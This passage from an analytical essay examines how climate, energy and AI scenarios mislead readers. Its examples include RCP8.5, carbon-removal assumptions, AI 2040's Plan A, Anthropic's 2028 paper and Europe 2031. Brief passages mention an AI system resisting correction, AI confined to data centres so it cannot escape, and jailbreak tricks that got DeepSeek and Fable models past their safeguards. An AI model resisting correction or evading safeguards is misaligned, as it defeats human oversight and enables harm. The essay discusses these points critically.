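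Subtracting the medium scenario's final figure of 2.9°C from 3.5°C gives 0.6°C of progress. Hausfather still puts it at around 0.7°C, but the difference is too small to matter because the 3.5°C is a rough estimate. Nobody can observe the world that would have existed without climate policy and cheap solar panels. The database behind the average dates from 2022, so some of its baselines already include cheaper clean energy, and the true progress since 2011 may be larger. Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows governments' policies, lowered its estimate for current policies by 1.0°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

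Climate policy did not produce all of the 0.7°C either. Hausfather and colleagues think clean energy would have become cheaper even without the 2015 Paris climate agreement, although German, Japanese and Chinese support for solar power helped bring prices down.

### "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

In an executive order of May 2025, Donald Trump's administration complained that federal agencies had relied on RCP8.5. It correctly added that scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading".

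A year later, on 16 May 2026, Trump went much further, writing on Truth Social that the UN's leading climate body, presumably the IPCC, had confessed that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House amplified the post. The IPCC had made no such admission. It doesn't write the scenarios, and the researchers who do had said that one of them was no longer plausible, which is different from saying a prediction had failed.

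Trump repeated the claim on 23 November, after that year's UN climate talks had failed. According to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026), he said that activists always called their extreme assumptions "settled science", and this time that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier science. In *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, Yandell (2026) found that this had not happened and that he was probably distorting the same change of scenarios.

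The dismissal predates these posts. Pielke and Ritchie noted in 2021 that opponents of climate policy were using RCP8.5 to attack climate science as a whole, but conceded that the opponents had "a good point" about the scenario itself. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, a 2025 Energy Department report portrayed high-end scenarios as failed predictions to argue that people exaggerate the risks. The government released the report to justify ending the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases, though its final rule in February 2026 no longer relied on the report. After the scenario's retirement, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* said that it had "propped up the climate 'crisis' narrative".

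Like the people he attacks, Trump mistakes RCP8.5 for the expected course of climate change. Without that mistake, he could not present its retirement as refuting what was expected. Researchers and campaigners had told the public for years that RCP8.5 was the expected course, which made his claim easy to believe. A reader who had known it as a case near the top of the range would have been less surprised when it was retired. Van Vuuren compares the scenarios to estimates of when a driver will arrive. It makes sense to allow for a traffic jam at the start of the journey, and a driver who meets none was not wrong to consider it.

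How much readers should now lower their estimate of warming depends on what they believed before. Someone who expected 4.5°C because of the label should lower it by more than 1.5°C, and someone who took 3.5°C from the average baseline should lower it by about 0.6°C. Neither has reason to go below the medium scenario's 2.9°C just because an extreme scenario has been dropped.

The chance of extreme warming has fallen but has not disappeared. Hausfather estimates that the medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. In the high scenario, the chance by 2150 is about 60%, and about a fifth of the model runs pass 5°C. These estimates come from a simple model, and van Vuuren notes that temperatures have recently risen faster than in the scenarios, which might mean that the climate is more sensitive than scientists thought. No scenario now keeps warming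 below 1.5°C throughout, and those that return to about that level depend on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air.

Many of the RCP8.5 studies are still useful if readers attach their findings to a temperature instead of a date. A finding that a crop fails at 3°C, for example, doesn't depend on how much coal people burn, but a predicted failure date of 2060, based on when RCP8.5 reaches 3°C, is probably too early. Hausfather and colleagues add that the IPCC now rates the risks at any given level of warming higher than it used to, so some of the damage people once associated with RCP8.5 could arrive at lower temperatures.

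## Assuming the problem will be solved

Climate scenarios that return warming to about 1.5°C by 2100 rely on removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. A modeller who assumes this will work can truthfully report that the target is still within reach. A minister who hears only that result may think there is time to spare, not knowing that the modeller assumed the hardest part of the solution would work. Reassuring scenarios about energy and AI can mislead people in the same way, whether or not anyone intends it.

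### Carbon removal in climate models

How far temperatures rise depends largely on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit. Scientists can therefore turn a temperature target into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, put the budget for a likely chance of staying below 2°C at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes from 2016, when the world was emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year. Later removal lets people emit more in the meantime:

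total emissions allowed = carbon budget + later removals

A budget of 800 billion tonnes, for example, lasts 20 years at the 2016 rate, or 40 if people also remove 800 billion tonnes later in the century. Anderson and Peters examined 76 scenarios that met the 2°C target, and in many of them the removals were about as large as the remaining budget. If the world followed such a scenario and the removal failed, it would emit roughly twice its budget.

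Most of this removal came from growing plants, which absorb carbon dioxide, then burning them for energy and burying the gas released. The crops typically covered one to two times the area of India. Only one large demonstration facility existed in 2016, yet many scenarios had the technology in large-scale use as early as 2030. Modellers generally published net emissions, with the removals subtracted, which Anderson and Peters thought unintentionally hid the scale of the removals.

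Modellers also look for the cheapest route to a target, and give less weight to costs that fall further in the future. Say that cutting a tonne of emissions today costs $100 and removing a tonne in fifty years costs $500. At a typical discount rate of 5% a year, the later cost counts as:

$500 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $44

Waiting looks like the cheaper choice, but only because the calculation treats the removal as certain to work.

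Anderson and Peters called reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They wanted governments to fund research on it but to plan as if it would not work at scale. They also warned that if it failed, warming could match the 4°C "business as usual" path. That comparison now looks too alarming, since Hausfather estimates that the policies in place in 2025 would lead to 2.9°C of warming by 2100.

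### Whether the promise caused delay

McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that carbon removal is the latest in a series of promised technologies that made delay easier. Around the time of the 1992 Rio summit, governments hoped for a nuclear revival and better energy efficiency. In the 2000s the promise was carbon capture, which would cut emissions from fossil-fuel power plants by up to 90%. It got little further than research facilities, but companies could build new fossil plants by calling them "capture-ready". Each technology entered the models as a cheaper way to meet the target, but after further delay, modellers could no longer meet the target without it.

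McLaren and Markusson say the delay was not necessarily intentional, and that scientists and modellers may have made the promises in good faith. If so, this was not misuse as defined earlier, though readers could still end up too confident. Their evidence is a history drawn mainly from Britain. It shows promises and delay occurring together, which would also happen if governments had already decided to wait and then looked for a technology to justify the decision.

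Lackner and colleagues made a similar objection to Anderson and Peters in a letter to *Science*; the exchange is reprinted in *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (Geoengineering Monitor, 2016). They wrote that nobody had shown that faith in carbon removal caused any delay, and that countries' habit of leaving the effort to others explained the delay well enough. They compared removal to throwing a drowning person a life preserver, which might not work but is better than not throwing one.

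Anderson and Peters replied that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device might exist one day. They pointed out that scenarios without removal use much less fossil fuel. This shows how a model's results depend on its assumptions, but it doesn't show that any government would have cut emissions faster. Anderson and Peters also wrote that policymakers did not properly understand how much removal the models assumed, so few ministers can have delayed because they were counting on it. The assumption could still have caused delay indirectly, if ministers heard that 2°C was achievable and accepted this without asking how.

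Some modellers accepted part of the criticism. *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed* (van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues, 2017) noted that nearly all 2°C scenarios used carbon dioxide removal, while investment in it was small. *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Rogelj and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the reliance on removal to how modellers had set the problem. They had asked for the cheapest way to reach a temperature by 2100, without limiting how hot the world got before then. The paper's new method fixes when emissions reach net zero and how much carbon dioxide people emit until then. Modellers then have to choose openly how much removal follows.

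*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the world was removing about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost all of it through established methods, mainly forests and soils. Novel methods, including the plant-burning technology in the models, removed 2 million tonnes. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100 with the fastest emissions cuts, total removal reaches 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050, while countries have pledged 3.6 billion.

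Novel carbon removal has been growing by 40% a year, which would take it from 2 million tonnes to about 11 million by 2030. The scenarios assume 70 million, so removal would have to double every year. Companies have built only about 20% of the capacity they planned in recent years.

These figures are for scenarios in which countries start cutting emissions at once. Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *The CDR gap*, calculate that a ten-year delay would raise the removal needed by 2100 from 841 billion tonnes to 1,005 billion. Because land is limited, the contribution from forests and soils barely changes, so the extra removal would have to come from the novel methods. Even so, emissions cuts account for at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero in cost-effective scenarios that meet the Paris goal.

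### Energy outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, used to include a Current Policies Scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, a baseline that counted only policies already in force. The agency dropped it after 2019 and relied more on its Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts policies that governments have formally proposed. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said the United States would leave the IEA unless it changed how it worked. The agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario that November.

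The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, but doesn't prove it. The United States was then repealing climate policies, which gave analysts a good reason, apart from any pressure, to want such a baseline. Oil demand rises to about 113 million barrels a day by 2050 in the restored scenario, whereas it peaks at about 102 million around 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario.

The IEA said that neither scenario was a forecast, but supporters of more drilling took the restored scenario as an admission that oil demand would keep growing. It is the comforting scenario for oil exporters because it assumes that new technologies such as electric cars spread slowly. The agency estimated that warming would reach about 2.9°C by 2100 under the same scenario, so anyone who quotes the oil figure as good news should quote the temperature too.

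In a 2022 study in *Nature Communications*, Robert Brecha and colleagues used a climate model to test several scenarios that oil companies had published for meeting the Paris goals. Warming peaked at about 1.7°C in BP's Rapid scenario and Equinor's Rebalance, and at about 1.8°C in Shell's Sky. The researchers judged all three inconsistent with the Paris Agreement, which aims for "well below" 2°C and for efforts to stop at 1.5°C. That judgment depends on how strictly one reads "well below", because all three central estimates are under 2°C. Sky also assumed some 10,000 large carbon-capture plants, when the world had fewer than 50.

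### Two calm accounts of AI

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, describes the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as something people will mostly adapt to without much difficulty. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", and expected 2026 to bring AI systems that could find new insights and 2027 to bring robots that could do real-world tasks. He predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before.

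Altman acknowledged serious safety issues. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not explain how anyone would solve alignment, or what his company should do if it could not. His main reason for calm was that people had already adapted to remarkable tools like ChatGPT. That is decent evidence that they can get used to better tools, but it does little to show that they could correct a system that resisted correction.

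Altman doesn't argue in the essay that governments should do nothing, and he wanted a public conversation about the limits on AI to start soon. A month earlier, though, he had told US senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. A lobbyist could combine the essay with that statement to argue that approval is unnecessary because the transition will be gentle. But the essay offers no evidence that it will be gentle if alignment fails.

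Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for calm on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguished inventing AI methods from building useful products and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have time to notice problems and respond.

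This argument has more evidence behind it than Altman's, but it also relies on the assumption that the obstacles to adoption will hold where they matter most. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it can let AI choose treatments, but a criminal who wants to use AI to break into that hospital's computers does not, and neither does an AI company that uses a new model for its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor propose countering misuse by strengthening defences, partly with AI, because they doubt that anyone can keep the technology out of the wrong hands for long.

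They did not recommend leaving AI alone. Their proposals included:

- public money for research on AI's risks, and monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails
- incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- stronger defences against threats such as cyberattacks, whatever their source

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes restricting powerful models to a few companies, arguing that this would concentrate power and leave society fragile. It also recommends incident reporting, so an official who cites the paper as a reason to cancel such reporting is using its prediction that AI will remain a normal technology to reject its advice. Someone who thinks the prediction is wrong could still support most of the paper's recommendations.

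### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which things go well. *AI 2040* describes its scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", which makes it normative. In it, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains the main steps. (Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is not independent.)

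1. A series of alarming incidents convinces the US government that it has lost control of AI development. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race anyway.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.
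3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI systems about as capable as the most gifted humans. They keep these systems in data centres from which they cannot escape, and put them to work on alignment.
4. Around 2040, once experts are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons. Humans still make day-to-day policy.

This is a slowdown only compared with what the group otherwise expects. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The state supports everyone with a dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

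Plan A could be accused of selective optimism. The United States makes only good choices, "by narrative fiat" as Alexander puts it, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat if they can. Assuming that China will cheat if it can makes the plan more robust, since a deal that survives cheating doesn't need trust. But this leaves open whether an American government would make only good choices. A reader who commented on the group's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China at all. He thought they were more likely to take over the AI companies, an outcome he could not find in the scenario.

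The choice of optimistic assumptions also affects which policies look necessary. The scenario assumes a wise American president, but it could equally assume that both governments slow down because AI is disrupting politics at home. Inspecting every data centre would then seem less urgent.

Some of the technical steps depend on one another. The group estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them, which is why the plan can proceed slowly. If inspectors found only 90% of the chips, the hidden share would be nearly seven times as large, and building a dangerous AI would presumably take less time. In the plan, politics also improves in the 2030s because voters and politicians come to trust advice from AI forecasters. That advice has to be sound years before anyone has solved alignment, and confining an AI to a data centre does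 not stop it from giving bad advice.

The authors reply that they are describing what should happen and that it is "plausible enough to aim for". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". According to Alexander, Kokotajlo also sees the plan as a minimum standard: anyone proposing a different policy has to say where it leads and whether that is better. The dates are provisional, and the group says it would recommend going slower if safety required it.

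This is a good answer to the complaint that Plan A is unlikely to be adopted, because a recommendation doesn't have to be likely. The chance of adoption still matters when choosing what to campaign for. Suppose Plan A would remove all the danger but has a 2% chance of adoption, while a modest safety law would remove 10% of the danger and has a 50% chance. On these invented figures, campaigning for the law removes 5% of the danger on average, and campaigning for Plan A removes 2%. Supporters of Plan A could respond that publishing a detailed plan raises its chances, or that a crisis could raise them suddenly.

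An AI company that cited Plan A as evidence that development of superintelligence can safely go ahead would be misusing it, because the safety in the story comes from a treaty, inspections and a ten-year delay that do not exist.

### How wrong calm forecasts have been

Many people are relaxed about AI because they expect to have plenty of time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked that expectation against 18 months of progress. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

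| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

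Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Even AI 2027, which many readers considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion a year.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, though Todd says formally validating it could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A ministry relying on the survey would have expected almost thirty years to prepare for AI of that ability, but would have had less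 than two. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts were too high or about right. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. Altman's prediction of new insights in 2026 was correct. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, even though AI's abilities have grown much faster than most people expected.

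Forecasts made closer to the event did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared earlier predictions with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%.

Todd's misses are also not independent. He attributes many of his own to one mistake, doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Ten forecasts that fail for the same reason are weaker evidence of a general bias than ten that fail for different reasons. If progress slowed, forecasters who now extend the faster trend would all be wrong in the other direction.

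## Offering two futures and only one acceptable choice

Scenarios that are each plausible can still mislead people when someone presents them as a pair. Say a mayor wants a tram line, and her report describes two versions of the city in 2040. One has the tram and a busy centre, and the other has no tram and streets of boarded-up shops. Either could happen. But residents who read the report will probably conclude that the tram decides which city they get, and the report gives them no reason to believe that. The mayor has left out two of the four possibilities:

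| | The centre thrives | The centre declines |
|---|---|---|
| The city builds the tram | In the report | Left out: people shop online anyway, and the city is in debt |
| The city doesn't build it | Left out: low rents and better buses attract new businesses | In the report |

What residents need to know is how much the tram would improve the odds:

benefit = P(centre thrives, if the city builds the tram) − P(centre thrives, if it doesn't)

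A resident who has seen only the mayor's two futures may think the good one has a 100% chance of happening with the tram and a 0% chance without it. If the chances are really 60% and 50%, the tram adds ten percentage points, and the city can ask whether that is worth the money.

A reader can test any such pair by trying to name a plausible future in which people adopt the policy and it fails, and another in which they reject it and things go well. Both can exist even when the policy is good. People who wear seat belts sometimes die in crashes, and most people who don't wear them get home safely. But anyone who recommends a policy still has to show that it improves the odds, and two stories can't show that. Occasionally one of the missing futures doesn't exist. Nobody can describe a plausible future in which a patient with type 1 diabetes gives up insulin and stays well, so a doctor who offers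 that patient only two futures is being accurate.

### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Paired futures are common in writing about AI; *AI 2027*, for example, has two endings. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, uses paired futures to discuss competition between the United States and China.

In the first future, American policymakers tighten controls on the chips that companies need to build advanced AI. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. Democracies set the rules for AI, and the United States can bargain with Beijing from a position of strength. In the second future, policymakers don't act. Chinese models stay close behind, China adopts AI faster than the United States does, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries. Chinese hackers get further into other countries' critical infrastructure, and authoritarian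 governments automate repression.

To reach the first future, Anthropic asks for three things:

- stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop smuggling and to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres
- action against "distillation attacks", in which a company uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them
- government support for exporting American AI

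All three would help Anthropic's business. In the good future, Chinese AI companies can't compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion that May, and it soon filed to sell shares to the public, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. As with warnings from AI companies, this financial interest is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't refute them.

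In the paper's introduction, Chinese companies end up "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the full scenario they are "only a few months behind". Anthropic also estimates that American models were at least several months ahead when the paper came out. The gap between American and Chinese models in the intolerable future is therefore much like the gap in May 2026. That future is worse mainly because of other assumptions, above all that China would adopt AI faster.

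Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that assumption in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. China has strong cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Anthropic expects armed forces to field new AI abilities within weeks, whereas Ding's research found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also objects to presenting only two futures. He thinks the claim that competitive Chinese AI would entrench repression around the world reverses an old mistake, the once common belief that the internet would spread democracy.

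Some of Ding's points are weaker. He mocks Anthropic for moving its date, because its chief executive wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. But Anthropic says it expects such AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates. A reader of the newsletter complained that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid progress. Todd's results support both Ding and the reader, because AI's abilities have advanced faster than most forecasts predicted, while its economic effects have not.

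In some possible futures, the United States adopts Anthropic's policies and they fail. Competition among American companies would still push them to skip safety precautions, even with the large lead over China that Anthropic argues would relieve this pressure. A democratic government might also use its lead for repression at home. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance.

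In another plausible future, the United States rejects the policies and things go well. Controls stay as they are, Chinese models remain a few months behind, and American businesses adopt AI faster, as they did with cloud computing. Neither government can pull far ahead, so the two agree on safety tests. Ding points out that tighter chip controls would make such cooperation harder, although Anthropic says it wants to talk to Chinese experts about safety.

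The paper is strongest on computing power. Anthropic answers the objection that controls will push China into making its own chips by citing an analysis that expected the Chinese company Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies also name the shortage of chips as a main obstacle. This is good evidence that controls slow China down.

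Anthropic also has evidence that Chinese models are less safe. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to care who leads, but it doesn't show that American companies would be more careful if their lead grew from several months to two years. Anthropic's case for safety depends on that assumption. Ding thinks researchers should examine it more closely, and cites a theoretical paper in which adding competitors sometimes makes a race safer.

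Anthropic openly recommends a policy, so readers can treat the paper as advocacy. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line. The introduction's statement about China overtaking America is harder to defend, because a busy official may read no further.

### A story about Europe

On 12 June, less than a month after the paper came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two newest models, Mythos 5, which was mostly for vetted organisations, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Martin, the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so the company blocked all its customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic wants other countries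 to build on American AI, but the order had shown them how quickly they could lose access to it.

The day before the order, a group of European AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors had published a story about this kind of dependence. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, follow Caroline, a European Commission official who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously, and her friend Christian, who runs an AI company in California. The early chapters use real events from January 2025 onwards. Then the invented ones begin:

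- In 2027 criminals use a powerful, freely available model to attack computer systems. The worst-hit organisations are those that had already switched to weaker European AI, ahead of a proposed law that would require it for critical public services.
- In 2029 computing power runs short, and the United States rations access to its best models by country. Most of Europe loses half its allocation.
- In 2030 an American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories.
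- In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that the whole chip industry needs.

Europe then has three options: become an American protectorate, side with China, or refuse both and decline alone. An epilogue set in 2034 explains what Europe should have done in 2026.

The Europe 2031 website describes the story as "not meant to be a prediction" but "an attempt to shake the continent into action". Its authors wrote most of it in their free time and took no money from the AI industry. Europe 2031 recommends a coalition of middle-sized powers, looser labour laws with more support for displaced workers, investment in robotics, and a positive vision of AI. But its main recommendation is to build data centres on an enormous scale, in partnership with American companies. In return, Europe would keep the sites under its own jurisdiction and get guaranteed access to the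 best models.

Frederike Kaltheuner worked out the size of this plan in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. The authors want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031. On their assumptions about growth, that means 55 gigawatts, up from about 2. Running all year, it would use:

55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 terawatt-hours

That is more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024.

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* cites a Guardian report that members of the European Parliament had read the story and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. Kaltheuner, who attended many private meetings about it, says that within weeks the discussion moved from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get access to the best American models, whatever it took. It is hard to know how much of this the story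 caused, since the American order came a day after the story and would have alarmed the same people by itself.

### Testing the story's remedy

The June order is evidence for one of the story's premises, that Washington will cut off its allies. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, notes that the story's authors had not expected Europe to lose access to leading models until 2029. However, the real order was about security, not scarcity, and lasted 18 days. The order is also evidence against the story's remedy, because it applied to foreigners wherever they were, so data centres in Europe would not have kept Europeans connected to Fable.

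Daan Juijn, a co-author, defended the remedy by saying that few European firms can build data centres at this scale. He told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil. But Caroline says in the epilogue that the extra capacity would have been enough for most European customers. If those customers were using it, cutting the power would hurt them first. Kaltheuner adds that a guarantee of access would not have prevented the rationing in the story, which is a routine American decision in a shortage.

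Max von Thun begins *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* with a future that the scenario leaves out. In his version of March 2031, Europe has borrowed hundreds of billions of euros to subsidise American data centres, and many of them stand idle because the AI bubble has burst. The United States invades Greenland, Europe retaliates, and Washington switches off its cloud services. "It didn't have to be this way", he writes, because Europe could have invested in its own technology.

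Von Thun's story also offers two futures and only one acceptable choice, and he wrote it partly to show that the technique works for any policy. A reader's comment under his article describes one of the futures he omits. If investment in computing power keeps paying off, the leading companies can use their best models and their revenue to build better ones. Europe's own AI would then fall further behind, however much governments spent on it.

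Europe could also ignore the advice and do well. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes one in which AI stalls and smaller European models flourish. AI has not stalled, but a similar outcome doesn't require it to. Kaltheuner cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that other models now match the leading ones after three or four months on average, compared with one to two years in 2023–24. If that continues, a European factory could use a slightly older model at a lower price and lose little. The argument for only one acceptable choice depends on the gap becoming wide and lasting. It might, especially if AI speeds up its own development, but that would break with the recent trend.

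Some of the disagreement is about what American companies will run short of. Von Thun thinks they need customers, so Europe can bargain with access to its large market. Juijn told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, that he expects computing power to become so scarce that the companies will have little reason to keep serving Europe. If he is right, threatening to close the market will give Europe much less leverage.

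Juijn and colleagues mention that their own policy might fail. In the epilogue, Caroline wonders whether leaders who had forced it through would have lost power to populists, who would have undone it and left Europe worse off. By the end of the same interview she is in tears because Europe "did not even try". A whole chapter describes how the rival policy of buying European fails and organisations pay ransoms. Readers will find this failure easier to picture, and may therefore think it more likely.

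The authors also discount the EU's €200 billion AI fund because it consists largely of repackaged money and hoped-for private investment. They are less skeptical of American announcements, such as Nvidia's agreement to invest $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI's $300 billion deal with the software company Oracle. Officials in the story who find these deals circular come across as complacent. But most of that money was unspent too, and American promises should be discounted as much as European ones.

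Critics at a conference in Leuven complained that the authors had neglected safety. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American approach because of the safety consequences. The authors reply on their website that AI could cause human extinction, and that a weak Europe could do nothing to prevent it. That is a reasonable argument for wanting influence, but 55 gigawatts of data centres might speed up AI development without making it safer.

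Tim Hwang's parody *Brussels 2031* puts Caroline and Christian in a Europe where everything goes according to procedure. A High-Level Expert Group on Expert Groups finds there are too many expert groups. The continent's most successful AI company fills in compliance forms. By 2031 Europe has produced 700 strategy documents and 11 working data centres. In the epilogue, AI does less harm in Europe than anywhere else, but it also does less of everything else.

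Hwang's parody nominally supplies the missing future, in which Europe rejects the advice and all is well, but he describes a Europe where nobody would want to live. His readers will probably finish with much the same opinion of Brussels as readers of the original. He presents rules and data centres as alternatives, though a continent can have plenty of both. But the piece is so plainly a joke that few people will take it as evidence about 2031.

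### How a story about a race can help to start one

A scenario in which a rival wins can make its readers race, and their racing can make the rival race too. Take two governments that would both prefer to develop AI slowly. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one of them:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 7 | 4 |

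If *p* is the probability that the other government races, then on average:

value of holding back = 10(1 − *p*)

value of racing = 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p*

Holding back is better as long as *p* is below 3/7, or about 43%. A minister who puts *p* at 30% will hold back, but if a vivid account of the rival's triumph raises her estimate to 50%, she will race. The rival notices her new data centres, raises its own estimate and races as well. The scenario now seems to have been accurate, although both governments might have held back if nobody had written it. RCP8.5's defenders credited warnings with helping to prevent the outcomes they described, but this warning has the opposite effect.

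The result depends on the payoffs. If racing against a government that holds back were worth 12 instead of 7, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Both governments would then race even if no one published a scenario, and a minister who refused to read one would lose.

Nobody knows which of these describes the United States and China. Anthropic points out that China began its big investments in chipmaking years before the American controls, so its paper can't have started the competition. The paper also quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the arrival of Mythos to facing a "Gatling gun" with swords. The analyst was reacting to a real model, which probably alarms governments more than a story does. Still, a Chinese official who reads that an American company wants to "lock in" a lead of up to two years has good reason to raise his estimate of *p*.

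Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, rejects the argument that "if we don't build it, someone else will". He thinks that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. This relies heavily on governments showing restraint, and governments have started wars that ruined them. His advice that Europe should leave the contest for the most powerful model to others and concentrate on putting useful AI to work is easier to defend, because Europe can do that well without finishing first in anything.

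Caroline tells people who would rather not choose that refusing "looks like keeping our options open", but isn't. She is right that staying out of a real competition is a decision with consequences. Europe therefore needs a policy, but that doesn't show it needs hers. Kaltheuner points out that a government can err either way, by dismissing a danger that is real or committing itself to one that isn't.

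Some measures make sense in either case. Von Thun rejects most of Europe 2031 but supports its proposed coalition of middle-sized powers, though he wants the members to build their own AI, while Europe 2031 mainly proposes that they bargain for access. Europe 2031 also suggests that the coalition could mediate between Washington and Beijing. If it could show each government what the other was building, ministers could base their estimate of *p* on evidence rather than a story.

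## How a hypothetical is reported as a finding

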